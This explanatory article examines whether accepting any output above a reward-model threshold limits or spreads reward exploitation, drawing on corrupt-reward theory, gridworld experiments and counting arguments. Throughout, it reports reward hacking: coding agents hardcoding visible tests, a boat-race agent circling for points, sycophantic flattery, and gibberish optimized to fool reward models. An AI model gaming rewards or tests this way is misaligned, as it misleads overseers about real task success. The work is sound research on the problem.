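# Does accepting any output above a reward-model threshold limit reward exploitation or spread it?

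## Reward models, over-optimization and the idea of a threshold

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the outputs of another AI system, usually text from a language model, to estimate how good people would find them. Developers use the scores to train language models and to pick the best of several candidate answers. The scores contain errors, and a system that searches hard for the highest score tends to find outputs whose scores are badly wrong. One proposed remedy is satisficing, an idea from economics. Developers set a threshold score that counts as good enough, treat every output that reaches it as equally good, and choose among those outputs, ideally at random. The weakness of this method is that it also accepts outputs that reached the threshold because of a scoring error.

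### Learning a score from comparisons

Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a helpful answer, so developers approximate one by training a model on human judgments. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of Reddit posts. Paid labelers read a post and two summaries of it, then chose the one they thought was better. The team used 64,832 of these comparisons to train reward models, which are language models with an extra output layer that returns a single number for a post and its summary. They then trained another language model to write high-scoring summaries through reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that makes an output more probable when it earns a high reward.

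A formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952 relates the scores to people's choices. If r(y) is the score of output y, the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). When the scores are equal, this probability is 50%. When y₁ scores one point higher, it is about 73%, and when y₁ scores three points higher, about 95%. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which pushes the scores of chosen outputs up and those of rejected outputs down.

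Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of a course on learning from human feedback that only differences between scores matter here, so adding the same constant to all of them changes no prediction. A threshold of 2 therefore means nothing by itself. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries in their data averaged 0. On that scale, a threshold of 0 would mean "as good as the average human summary, by the model's estimate". But each comparison is between two answers to the same prompt, so the comparisons still don't tie the scale for one prompt to the scale for another.

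### Why the score errs

The score r is the proxy reward, which stands in for the true reward, meaning how well the output meets the designers' intent. Nobody can observe the true reward directly, so experiments often use the score of a larger "gold" reward model in its place.

On ordinary outputs, the proxy can be about as reliable as a person. Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on summaries of news articles, a kind of text it had not been trained on. It agreed with labelers 66.5% of the time, while labelers agreed with one another 66.9% of the time. The team was still unsure how far one could optimize against such a model before its scores became useless, because it has limited capacity and was trained on few comparisons, from a fairly narrow range of summaries.

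Optimization moves outputs outside that range. *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as a distribution shift. People judge outputs from one distribution, but training on their judgments creates another, so the reward model must score outputs of a kind that the comparisons barely cover. The text gives length as an example. If longer answers were usually better in the comparisons, the reward model may give higher scores for length itself, and strong optimization will find long answers that are no better.

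Another kind of error may persist even with more data of the same sort. In the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a reward model compresses many qualities into one number, so very different outputs can share a score. Their example is a flawed proxy that gives the same score to a valid proof and a wholly fabricated argument. No threshold on r can separate two outputs with the same r.

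### What exploits look like

An exploit is an output with a high proxy reward and a low true reward. Padding is the most familiar case. Stiennon and colleagues asked labelers to improve summaries with small edits. When the edits made a summary shorter, the reward model scored the improved version higher 62.6% of the time, while human judges preferred it 76.4% of the time.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested five such weaknesses by rewriting answers to exaggerate one feature and leave the rest alone. The features were length, list formatting, jargon, flattering agreement with the user, and vagueness. When the question is about the health benefits of exercise, the flattering version congratulates the user on an "insightful question" and includes almost nothing about health. Across all five features, the reward models' choices conflicted with the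 human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness they did so more than half the time. The reward models favored flattery about as often as the human judges did, so part of the error there lies in the human judgments, and a reward model that fitted them perfectly would reproduce it. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of where this can lead. After an update in April 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o told a user who claimed to be both "god" and a "prophet" that this was incredibly powerful.

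Padding and flattery are normal prose, but a model optimized too far can also produce garbled text. Stiennon and colleagues published samples from a model they had deliberately over-optimized. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge, an untrustworthy girlfriend and a wish to take up gymnastics were all nearly the same garbled complaint, with the same misspellings and mostly with a closing "pls" or "pls halp". A language model before reward training produces padded answers all the time but would hardly ever produce this complaint. That difference will matter for any rule that selects outputs partly by how probable they were before that training.

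In programming, the proxy is often a set of automated tests. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave AI coding agents 30 large tasks with visible tests that checked features one at a time, then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Anthropic's Claude Code, for example, scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line lookup table of the visible test inputs. A test suite is not a learned reward model, but it fails in a similar way. Its score can't rise once every test passes, so picking the top score and accepting anything above a high enough threshold become the same policy.

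### Over-optimization and how to measure the push

Over-optimization means optimizing a proxy reward so far that the true reward falls while the proxy reward still rises. Lambert distinguishes it from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task. In over-optimization, the gain in proxy reward is real, but the proxy never quite matched the goal. This is a case of Goodhart's law, popularly stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Stiennon and colleagues found that light optimization produced summaries that labelers liked better, but further optimization produced worse ones, and eventually the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with the labelers' preferences.

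Researchers measure a method's optimization strength against a reference distribution π, the distribution of outputs before optimization. The simplest method, best-of-n, draws n outputs from π and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. With n = 1 it applies no optimization, and as n grows it tends to select outputs with higher, rarer proxy rewards.

KL divergence measures how far a new distribution p has moved from π. It is the average of log(p(y)/π(y)) over outputs y drawn from p, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. If p and π are identical, the divergence is zero. If p makes each of its outputs a hundred times as probable as π did, the divergence is log 100, or about 4.6 nats. In training, Stiennon and colleagues subtracted a multiple of this log-ratio from the reward, partly to keep the model close to the sort of text the reward model had seen. This penalty lowers the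 reward for extreme outputs, but between two outputs equally far from π, training still always favors the one with the higher score.

### Satisficing

A threshold removes that preference for more. The idea goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who doubted in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955) that people compare all their options and take the best. He suggested that they work with an aspiration level, valuing every outcome at 1 if it is satisfactory and 0 if it is not. Someone selling a house might regard $15,000 as acceptable and take the first offer that is high enough. A chess player likewise looks for a "good" move, not necessarily the best one.

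The word "satisficing" came a year later, in a follow-up article. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, reduce Simon's basic model to three steps: set an aspiration level, search until an option meets it, and adjust the level if none does within a fixed period. They also report the standard objection that it seems odd to value everything above the aspiration level equally. Any seller would rather have $25,000 than $16,000, for example. Simon had foreseen this objection and gave two answers. The seller may never face both offers at once, and a two-valued scale may be a fair approximation when extra money matters little to the seller.

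Neither answer carries over directly to reward models. Simon's satisficer lacks information and computing power, but a higher offer really is better for the seller, who gives up some money to save effort by ignoring the difference. With a reward model, the higher-scoring output may be the worse one, so ignoring the difference might help even apart from the effort saved. This is a new argument for satisficing, which Simon's work does not establish.

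### Three choice rules and the exploit share

Let τ be the threshold, and let the acceptable set A = {y : r(y) ≥ τ} contain every output whose proxy reward reaches it, exploits included. Write |A| for the number of outputs in A, which must be finite, and π(A) for the probability that an output from the reference distribution lands in A. Let E be the set of exploits. The exploit share is the probability that the chosen output is an exploit, and it depends on the rule for choosing:

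| Rule | Probability of choosing output y | Exploit share |
|---|---|---|
| Maximize | 1 for the output with the highest r, 0 for all others | 1 if that output is an exploit, otherwise 0 |
| Uniform rule | 1/\|A\| for y in A, 0 elsewhere | \|E ∩ A\| / \|A\| |
| Reference-weighted rule | π(y)/π(A) for y in A, 0 elsewhere | π(E ∩ A) / π(A) |

Simon's house seller roughly follows the last of these rules. Drawing outputs from π one at a time and stopping at the first that reaches τ gives exactly the reference-weighted distribution, after 1/π(A) draws on average. A related design, the quantilizer, samples from a top fraction of π and has its own guarantees. The uniform rule ignores π and gives every accepted output the same probability, so an odd string that no language model would write is as likely as a natural sentence.

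The rules can differ widely in how often they produce an exploit, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 outputs reach the threshold, of which 40 are sound answers and 60 are exploits. The sound answers are natural text and have a combined probability of 19% under π. The exploits are mostly strange and have a combined probability of 1%. No exploit scores below the threshold, and the single highest-scoring output is an exploit. Maximizing therefore produces an exploit every time. The uniform rule produces one 60% of the time, and the reference-weighted rule does so 5% of the time (0.01/0.20). Drawing from π with no selection produces an exploit 1% of the time.

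Whether a threshold curbs or spreads exploits therefore depends on what it is compared with. In this example, the reference-weighted rule produces a twentieth as many exploits as maximizing does, but five times as many as the reference distribution. If the highest-scoring output were a sound answer instead, maximizing would never produce an exploit. The two threshold rules would still produce them 60% and 5% of the time, which is more often than either maximizing or the reference distribution.

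The reference-weighted rule raises the rate of exploits above that of π exactly when exploits reach the threshold more often than other outputs do. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove related results for best-of-n and for training with a KL penalty, showing that flattery increases when flattering answers are over-represented among the original model's high-reward outputs. Exploits have high proxy rewards by definition, so the condition will usually hold unless the threshold lies above most of their scores. Accepting only high-scoring outputs should therefore produce more exploits than not selecting at all, though the better answers that selection also brings may justify the increase.

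Exploits can make up 100% of the acceptable set. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) reports experiments with programming problems in which one expected value in the visible tests is wrong, so every correct solution fails one test. If the threshold is "all tests pass", the acceptable set contains only exploits, regardless of the rule used to choose from it. Lowering the threshold by one test adds the correct solutions to the set.

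One view is that a threshold limits exploitation because it removes the reason to push beyond a good score to extreme ones, where the reward model is most likely to be wrong. The opposing view is that a threshold spreads exploitation because any exploit that reaches it becomes as acceptable as a sound answer, including many that a maximizer would have rejected for a higher-scoring output.

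## The case that a threshold limits exploitation

The best theoretical argument for thresholds comes from a simpler setting than scoring text. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that moves among a finite number of states and observes a reward in each one, which is wrong in a few states. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, an agent that chooses at random among all states with an observed reward above a threshold loses little true reward, while an agent that seeks the highest observed reward can lose almost all of it.

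### The corrupt-reward model

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of a reinforcement learning problem. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states S, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward between 0 and 1 for each state. Everitt and colleagues add a corruption function, which turns a state's true reward into the reward that the agent observes there. A state is corrupt if the two rewards differ. Here, states correspond to outputs, the observed reward is the proxy reward, and a corrupt state with a high observed reward and a low true reward is an exploit.

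One of their examples is a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. The gap between observed and true reward is then as large as it can be. They considered assuming that the two never differ by more than some small ε, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. Under that assumption there would be little need for a threshold, since an agent that maximized observed reward would lose at most 2ε of true reward.

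They measure performance by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent collects than one that knows the true rewards from the start. The figures below are long-run averages per time step, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Each figure is the worst case across all environments that fit the assumptions.

Limiting exploitation requires some assumptions about how rewards can be corrupted. If any state can be corrupt in any way, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. To prove this, Everitt and colleagues take an environment and replace every true reward r with 1 − r, then adjust the corruption so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent can't tell the two environments apart, so it behaves identically in both, and the more true reward it gets in one, the less it gets in the other. Similarly, the robot can't tell from its observations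 whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes.

### The agent and its assumptions

The agent that does better walks at random until it has visited every state. It then lists all states with an observed reward of at least δ, picks one uniformly at random, goes there and stays. This is the uniform rule, with δ as the threshold. Everitt and colleagues call it a "quantilising agent", although it doesn't use the reference distribution that a quantilizer normally has.

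Their result needs four assumptions:

- At most q states are corrupt. (Here q is a number of states, not a fraction.)
- The agent can get from any state to any other, so it never falls into a trap.
- Every state has an action that keeps the agent there.
- High rewards are common. For every δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. At least half the states must therefore have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at least a tenth must have 0.9 or more.

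The authors say they assumed partly for convenience that agents can stay put and keep collecting reward, and they concede that this is rarely possible outside toy problems. They defend the last assumption more cautiously. They argue that rewards are often sparse in practice, but there are usually many ways to get some, so a weaker version of the assumption may often hold.

A language model that has to choose a single answer easily meets the two assumptions about movement, because it can go directly to any answer it has found. The assumption that high rewards are common is much harder to meet. Most possible strings of text are gibberish, and nobody could score them all. The theorem fits better if S is a limited pool of candidate answers, most of them decent.

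### Deriving the bound

Let A be the acceptable set, here the states on the agent's list. At most q of its members are corrupt, and in the worst case those are worth nothing. The rest are honest, so each has a true reward of at least δ. Since the agent picks every member with equal probability, it lands on an honest one with probability at least 1 − q/|A|. Its average true reward is therefore at least δ(1 − q/|A|). No agent can average more than 1, which gives

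regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/|A|).

The fraction q/|A| is an upper limit on the exploit share, so the guarantee depends on A being large. This is where the assumption about common high rewards comes in. It implies that A has at least (1 − δ)|S| members, and substituting that number gives

regret ≤ 1 − δ(1 − q/((1 − δ)|S|)).

This step has a small gap, because the assumption is about true rewards while A depends on observed ones. Corruption could make some good states look bad and so remove them from A. The bound still holds at the threshold chosen below, because only q states are corrupt, and each good state made to look bad leaves one fewer that could be a bad state made to look good. The derivation also assumes any state could be corrupt, although the full model lets designers mark some as safe.

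Raising δ now has two opposing effects. The honest states in A become better, but A may shrink, and then the corrupt states can make up more of it. Write x for q/|S|, the fraction of states that are corrupt. The guaranteed reward is δ(1 − x/(1 − δ)), and its derivative with respect to δ is 1 − x/(1 − δ)². Setting this to zero gives δ = 1 − √x, and so

regret ≤ 1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))².

Suppose 10 of 10,000 states are corrupt. The best threshold is then about 0.968. At least 316 states reach it, and at most 10 of those are corrupt, so the exploit share is at most about 3.2%. The regret is at most about 0.06, roughly half from accepting 0.968 when 1 was available and half from the exploits.

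The guarantee weakens quickly as corruption spreads. The bound is 0.19 when 1% of states are corrupt, 0.36 when 4% are, and 0.75 when 25% are. It also depends on the threshold. With 0.1% of states corrupt, thresholds of 0.9 and 0.99 both give a bound of about 0.11, but a threshold of 0.999 gives a bound of 1, which guarantees nothing.

### What a maximizer can lose

Everitt and colleagues also show how badly a maximizer can do under the same assumptions with only two corrupt states. Suppose one state has an observed reward of 1, higher than any other, but a true reward of only 1/|S|. The second has the lowest observed reward but a true reward of 1. A maximizer goes to the first state and never leaves, so its regret is 1 − 1/|S|, or 0.9999 with 10,000 states.

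An agent can do just as badly even if it knows the observed rewards may be false, treats them only as evidence, and maximizes expected true reward. After visiting every state, it settles on the one it believes is best. But in another environment with exactly the same observed rewards, that state is the worst, and the agent makes the same choice there. This result holds for nearly all the prior beliefs the agent could start with.

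This also shows that a threshold limits exploitation only if the agent chooses randomly among the acceptable states. An agent that always took the lowest-scoring acceptable state would be satisficing, but it would still commit to one predictable state, which could be corrupt.

The figures 0.06 and 0.9999 are both worst cases. If no state is corrupt, the maximizer has no regret in the long run, while the uniform rule can have regret of up to 1 − δ, or about 0.03 in the example. The uniform rule is therefore worth using only if there is some reason to expect corrupt states.

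### Why choosing at random helps

An agent can improve its worst case by acting at random. Everitt and colleagues compare this to Quicksort, a common method for sorting a list. Quicksort takes about n log n steps on average to sort n items, but up to about n² on unlucky inputs. For a thousand items, that is roughly ten thousand steps versus a million. In simple versions, the unlucky inputs include already sorted lists, which are common in practice. Shuffling the list first solves the problem, because no particular list is then reliably slow to sort.

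Choosing states at random doesn't reduce the risk of corruption if corrupt states are already randomly distributed, just as shuffling inputs doesn't help if they are already random. Suppose that corruption affects 0.1% of states regardless of their observed reward. The state with the highest observed reward then has a 0.1% chance of being corrupt, like any other. Choosing at random from the acceptable set leaves that risk unchanged and gives up some reward.

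In the paper's examples, however, the corrupt states are exactly the ones a maximizer goes to. Nobody has to put them there, because an error that inflates a state's reward also raises the state's rank. Large errors therefore collect at the top of the ranking even if errors are rare overall. The same thing happened with a learned reward model when OpenAI's over-optimized summarizer produced garbled complaints. Training found such rare text only because it scored so highly.

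A random choice protects against this because inflating a score beyond the threshold brings no further advantage, so a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 is no more likely to be chosen than an honest one at 0.97. Even an adversary who knew the rule could at most place all q corrupt states in the acceptable set, and the bound already allows for that.

This argument for a threshold assumes that the reward model's errors are concentrated among the highest-scoring outputs, and that they are few compared with the good outputs that also reach the threshold. Over-optimization is evidence for the first assumption. It is weak evidence for the second, because a maximizer can end up in an exploit whether there are ten exploits or ten million. The second assumption is false in the earlier invented example, where most of the outputs that reached the threshold were exploits.

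### A test in a gridworld

Everitt and colleagues illustrated the theory with a gridworld, a small board on which an agent moves from tile to tile. They used Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, software that runs reinforcement learning agents in a web browser. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. One, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave a reward of 0.1, and walking into a wall gave 0. Each agent had 100 runs of a million steps.

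Q-learning, a standard method that learns the long-term value of each action and mostly takes the best one, ended up on the corrupt tile. With four goal tiles on the board, its average observed reward was 0.924, but its average true reward was 0.009. A "softmax" version, which takes better-looking actions more often but not always, had a true reward of 0.111, so some randomness in the actions was not enough. The uniform rule had true rewards between 0.67 and 0.77 on the same board.

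Individual runs differ widely from these averages. The agent picks one tile and stays there, so its reward is either about 0.9 or, if it picks the corrupt tile, close to zero. With four goal tiles, about one run in five ended on the corrupt tile, whereas failure was almost certain without the rule.

The authors tried thresholds of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. By their definition, all three should give the same result, because each excludes the empty tiles and admits every goal tile and the corrupt tile. With g goal tiles, the agent should choose a goal tile with probability g/(g + 1) and earn 0.9 × g/(g + 1) on average. The table compares this prediction with the true rewards they reported.

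| Goal tiles | Predicted | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.378 | 0.133 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.594 | 0.621 | 0.504 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.738 | 0.666 | 0.765 |

The results for two and four goal tiles are roughly as predicted, given how much single runs vary, but the results for one goal tile are not. With one tile, the agent's reward fell steeply as the threshold rose, to almost nothing at 0.8. Chance can't plausibly explain this over 100 runs. Two of the figures are also below the theoretical minimum. With one honest and one corrupt tile in the acceptable set, the average true reward should be at least δ/2 (half the threshold), which is 0.25 for the middle threshold and 0.40 for the highest.

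The averages offer a clue to what went wrong. A goal tile adds the same amount to the observed and true rewards, while the corrupt tile adds 1 to the observed reward and nothing to the true one. The difference between the two averages is therefore roughly the share of time spent on the corrupt tile. With one goal tile, the observed rewards were 0.838, 0.943 and 0.979, so the agent spent about 46%, 81% and 93% of its time on the corrupt tile. Dividing the true reward by the remaining share of time gives about 0.70 for the goal tile at all three thresholds, whereas the same calculation with two and four goal tiles gives the correct value of 0.90.

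The single goal tile seems to have given a reward of 0.70, not 0.90. That would explain the result at a threshold of 0.8, because the goal tile should usually fall short of it, leaving only the corrupt tile in the acceptable set. It doesn't explain the result at 0.5. If the agent did choose with equal odds, the goal tile must have been missing from the acceptable set in about 60% of those runs, even though its average reward was well above the threshold.

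The agent may have underestimated the reward tile. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) describes the standard AIXIjs gridworld, where reward tiles are dispensers that give a fixed reward with a fixed probability. An agent that judged such a tile after only a few visits would sometimes see unusually few rewards and leave the tile out. Everitt and colleagues note that when rewards are random, the agent should revisit every state many times before it chooses. This explanation is a guess about their program, and a different fault in the selection step could have produced the same numbers.

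Under either explanation, the one-goal results are weak evidence against the uniform rule as defined, because the program apparently did not follow it. They do show how the rule can fail in practice. If the agent underestimates good options, those options drop out of the acceptable set, and the agent becomes more likely to choose the exploits that remain.

The gridworld also fails to meet another of the theorem's conditions. The authors derive the threshold of 0.8 from their formula, with one corrupt state in 25, for which the regret bound is 0.36. But that bound requires at least half of the tiles to have a true reward of 0.5 or more, and at most four did. The results with four goal tiles were good because those tiles outnumbered the corrupt tile four to one.

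In the shorter conference version of their paper, Everitt and colleagues report only the four-goal results. They warn that the loss may be much larger when there are many corrupt states or few high-reward states, but still consider the method a promising change to ordinary reinforcement learning.

### The boat race

Everitt and colleagues' most realistic example is a boat-racing game in which Amodei and Clark trained an agent in 2016. The agent found that it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, and it lost every race. Everitt and colleagues estimate that giving up about 20% of the observed reward would admit many policies (rules for what to do in each state) that win the race honestly. A maximizer would never choose those policies, because circling scores higher. A threshold about 20% below the top would make them as acceptable as circling.

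A racing boat can't pick one good state and stay there, so this case needs a more general version of the agent. This version looks for policies that collect enough observed reward and identifies the states that supply it. If a boat spends a quarter of its time in each of four states, two of which give a reward of 1, those two states each contribute 0.25 per step and together support the policy at a level of 0.5. The agent collects many such groups of states, draws one state at random from all of them, and follows the policy that state's group supports. The groups must not overlap, because many different policies can get their reward from the same corrupt state.

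The regret bound for this agent has the same form as before, 1 − δ(1 − q/|A|), where A now contains all the states in the groups. It is often much weaker, because a boat spends much of its time travelling between rewarding places and δ has to be lower. The agent would also have to estimate the value of every possible policy, and the authors say their definition is for theoretical purposes only. The 20% figure is an estimate about the game, not the result of an experiment with such an agent. This estimate makes it plausible that honest policies would enter the acceptable set, but how often the agent would choose one depends on how many states support them compared with the lagoon.

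## The case that a threshold spreads exploitation

Whether the racing boat would choose an honest policy depends on how many honest options and how many exploits reach the threshold. The case against thresholds is that exploits can far outnumber honest options, especially when the outputs are text. The uniform rule gives every output that reaches the threshold the same probability, so if exploits outnumber good answers by a million to one, it will almost always produce an exploit.

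Only the relative numbers of corrupt and good solutions are open to dispute, since the rest follows from the definitions. Everitt and colleagues themselves conclude that the threshold rule's success depends on how these numbers compare. The opposing argument is that their theorem is valid but its assumption that exploits are few is false.

### Counting strings

Language models write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible strings of 100 tokens. The other numbers here are invented. Suppose that about 10^90 of the strings are sensible answers to a question, which allows roughly eight reasonable choices for each token. Suppose also that one string in 10^300 is nonsense that the reward model scores above the threshold. Nobody would find such a string by chance, but there would still be 10^170 of them,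 or 10^80 for every sensible answer. Even if every sensible answer reached the threshold, the uniform rule would produce a sensible answer only about once in 10^80 tries.

The figure of one in 10^300 could be wrong by a wide margin without changing the result. Let V be the size of the vocabulary, b the number of sensible choices per token, L the length and f the fraction of all strings that are exploits. There are then f × V^L exploits and b^L sensible answers, so exploits are the majority when f is greater than (b/V)^L. This fraction shrinks very quickly as the text gets longer:

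| Length in tokens | Possible strings | Sensible answers | Exploits are the majority if they exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 8 | 1 in 6,250 |
| 10 | 10^47 | 10^9 | 1 in 10^38 |
| 100 | 10^470 | 10^90 | 1 in 10^380 |
| 1,000 | 10^4699 | 10^903 | 1 in 10^3796 |

Counting every output equally also favors long text. If an answer can have any length up to some limit, each extra token multiplies the number of possible strings by 50,000, so about 49,999 of every 50,000 strings have the maximum length. The same happens if only sensible text counts. With eight sensible choices per token, only about one answer in a billion would be ten or more tokens short of the limit. If the limit were 500 tokens, the uniform rule would nearly always use close to 500 tokens to answer a question about the capital of France. Reward models often favor long answers, so a threshold would do little to prevent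 this.

### Nonsense that scores well

The example assumes that some nonsense fools reward models, and there is good evidence that it does. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) includes an answer from a language model trained for too long against a learned reward. When asked for a company that gives back to the community, the model mostly repeated phrases like "ensure compliance and ensure quality and quality". The answer's proxy reward was 7.1, but a gold reward model gave it −0.9.

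More recent reward models have the same weakness. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained a language model to produce meaningless text that scores highly. Their main target was a reward model that had ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of such models. In their most successful attack, they collected eight outputs for each of 100 prompts, and all 800 scored higher than the answer to the same prompt from OpenAI's GPT-5, averaging 43.8 against 17.5. When the prompt was to write a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and fragments of several languages scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. On a second reward model, more than 92% of the outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers.

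These results show that high-scoring nonsense exists, but not that it is common, because training can find extremely rare strings. So Zhang and colleagues also scored strings of 2,048 tokens chosen uniformly at random. These averaged −3.4 on the main reward model, and none scored higher than GPT-5's answer. The researchers conclude that the model doesn't give text a high score just because it is unfamiliar.

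This test is far too small to settle whether the counting argument is right. Even if none of 800 random strings is an exploit, exploits could still make up one string in several hundred. A larger sample doesn't help much. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) scored 30,000 random strings of 1,024 tokens in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, but even a sample that size would probably miss exploits much rarer than one in 10,000. The counting argument would hold even if only one string in N were an exploit, where N is a number with hundreds or thousands of digits.

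The random scores still allow a rough estimate of how many strings would score as well as an average GPT-5 answer. For each prompt, the lowest of eight random strings scored −4.16 on average and the highest −2.33. If the scores follow a normal distribution, that spread implies a standard deviation of about 0.64. GPT-5's average score is then more than 32 standard deviations above the random average, and about one random string in 10^230 would reach it. The reward model's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so there are roughly 10^10460 strings of this length, and about 10^10230 of them would score at least as well as an average GPT-5 answer. Almost all of those would be nonsense, because there would be only about 10^1850 sensible answers, assuming eight choices per token.

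Nobody has checked whether the scores stay normally distributed so far from their average, so the figure of 10^230 could be badly wrong. But it would have to be wrong by thousands of orders of magnitude for sensible answers to be the majority. It may also understate the number of exploits. Kwa and colleagues found that random strings' scores looked roughly normal on one reward model, but on another they leaned slightly toward high values and had heavier tails than a normal distribution. The trained attacks also show that nonsense can score above 17.5.

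The second reward model provides more direct evidence. It scored about 1% of the random strings higher than GPT-5's answer, even though the average random string scored 16 points lower than the average GPT-5 answer. These high-scoring strings probably came from one or two prompts for which GPT-5's answer scored unusually badly. If developers set the threshold for such a prompt at the score of GPT-5's answer, they would accept at least 1% of all possible strings, nearly all of them meaningless.

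The argument is much weaker for very short answers, because researchers can check every possible one. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) asked "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as an answer. In one model with about 128,000 tokens, the 22 highest-scoring answers were words such as "freedom", "love" and "opportunity", and the strangest was ".life", which looks like computer code. A threshold just below these 22 would admit almost no exploits, even under the uniform rule.

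The researchers couldn't score every longer string, so they used an optimization method to search for high-scoring ones. Many of the highest-scoring results were ungrammatical, including one that ended "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!" This fits the table above, where exploits must be fairly common to outnumber sensible one-token answers but can outnumber sensible longer answers even when they are extremely rare.

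### What counts as one option

The exploit share under the uniform rule also depends on what counts as a separate option. Everitt and colleagues show this with an agent that chooses between two states using n actions. One action leads to an honest state with a reward just below 1. All the others lead to a corrupt state with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

A softmax agent, like the one in the gridworld, chooses among actions. Since nearly all the actions lead to the corrupt state, it ends up there nearly every time, however random its choices are. With 100 actions, 99 of which lead to the corrupt state, this happens at least 99% of the time. In the same environment, an agent that chooses between the two states with equal probability goes to the corrupt one only half the time.

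A threshold doesn't solve this problem if the agent applies it to actions. All 100 actions lead to a state with a high observed reward, so all 100 are acceptable, and 99 of them are exploits.

The same difficulty arises with policies. The paper describes an environment with one high-reward corrupt state and many ways to reach and leave it. Many policies then score highly because they all pass through that state, while policies that collect their reward elsewhere may score much lower. An agent that picks at random among the high-scoring policies is picking among different ways to collect the same false reward. This is why the paper's more general agent draws from non-overlapping groups of states.

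To see how large the effect can be, suppose the boat race has 24 states and four possible actions in each. A policy must specify an action for every state, even those the boat never reaches. If the boat circles through four states, the policy's actions in the other 20 make no difference, so 4^20, or about a trillion, policies produce exactly the same circling. A full lap visits all 24 states, so if each step requires a particular action, only one policy produces it. A uniform choice among policies would heavily favor circling in the lagoon because it visits so few states.

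Strings of text have the same problem. Five of the 22 top one-word answers were versions of "love" that differed only in capitals or spacing, so the uniform rule would give that answer five chances. This probably helps nonsense far more than good answers, because a correct answer to a factual question can vary only in its wording, while a meaningless string may have many tokens that could change without making it worse. But not every change would preserve the string's score. When Zhang and colleagues cut one set of their 2,048-token exploits to 1,792 tokens or fewer, the average score fell below GPT-5's.

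Counting each distinct flaw in the reward model once, like a corrupt state, would greatly reduce the exploit share, because all the strings that relied on the same flaw would share a single chance of being selected. But developers would need to know which flaw lay behind each high score, and if they knew that, they could remove the exploits directly.

### Would maximizing do any better?

Large numbers of exploits are a problem for other decision rules too. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove that a wide range of rules, including maximizing and satisficing, tend to choose from the larger of two sets of outcomes. In one of their examples, a simplified game of Pac-Man, going left leads to death and going right leads to either a cherry or an apple. Surviving is best in two-thirds of the possible ways to rank the three endings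 from best to worst.

The theorem is about what happens across many possible assignments of value. A reward model trained on human comparisons is only one of these, and it is far from arbitrary, so the theorem doesn't show that its highest scores go to exploits. It does show that exploits outnumbering good outputs is a problem for maximizing the score as well as for using a threshold. If scores had no connection with quality, the highest-scoring output would probably be an exploit too.

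The counting argument shows that the uniform rule can fail to curb exploitation, but not that it must be worse than maximizing. On the reward model that Zhang and colleagues attacked, the highest-scoring outputs they found were nonsense. A perfect maximizer would probably produce nonsense every time there, and the uniform rule would do so almost every time. The uniform rule is worse than maximizing only when the highest-scoring output is sound and many lower-scoring exploits still reach the threshold.

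Real maximizers are also far from perfect, which can help them. Picking the best of 16 answers from a language model means comparing only those 16, not searching through 10^470 strings. The uniform rule over all strings would be much worse than this method.

### Nobody samples strings uniformly

The obvious reply is that nobody would or could use the uniform rule over all strings. In the invented example, a system that drew strings uniformly would need about 10^300 draws to find an acceptable one. Real systems draw candidates from a language model, which hardly ever writes nonsense of this kind. Kwa and colleagues searched for high-scoring strings and calculated that the best one had a probability of about one in 10^582 under Llama 2-chat, an ordinary chat model. If 1% of the model's outputs reached the threshold, choosing among them in proportion to their original probability would make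 this string 100 times as likely, which is still effectively impossible.

Given this reply, the string example fails as a prediction about real systems, but it is still an argument against giving equal probability to every acceptable string. Developers can do something close to that without intending to.

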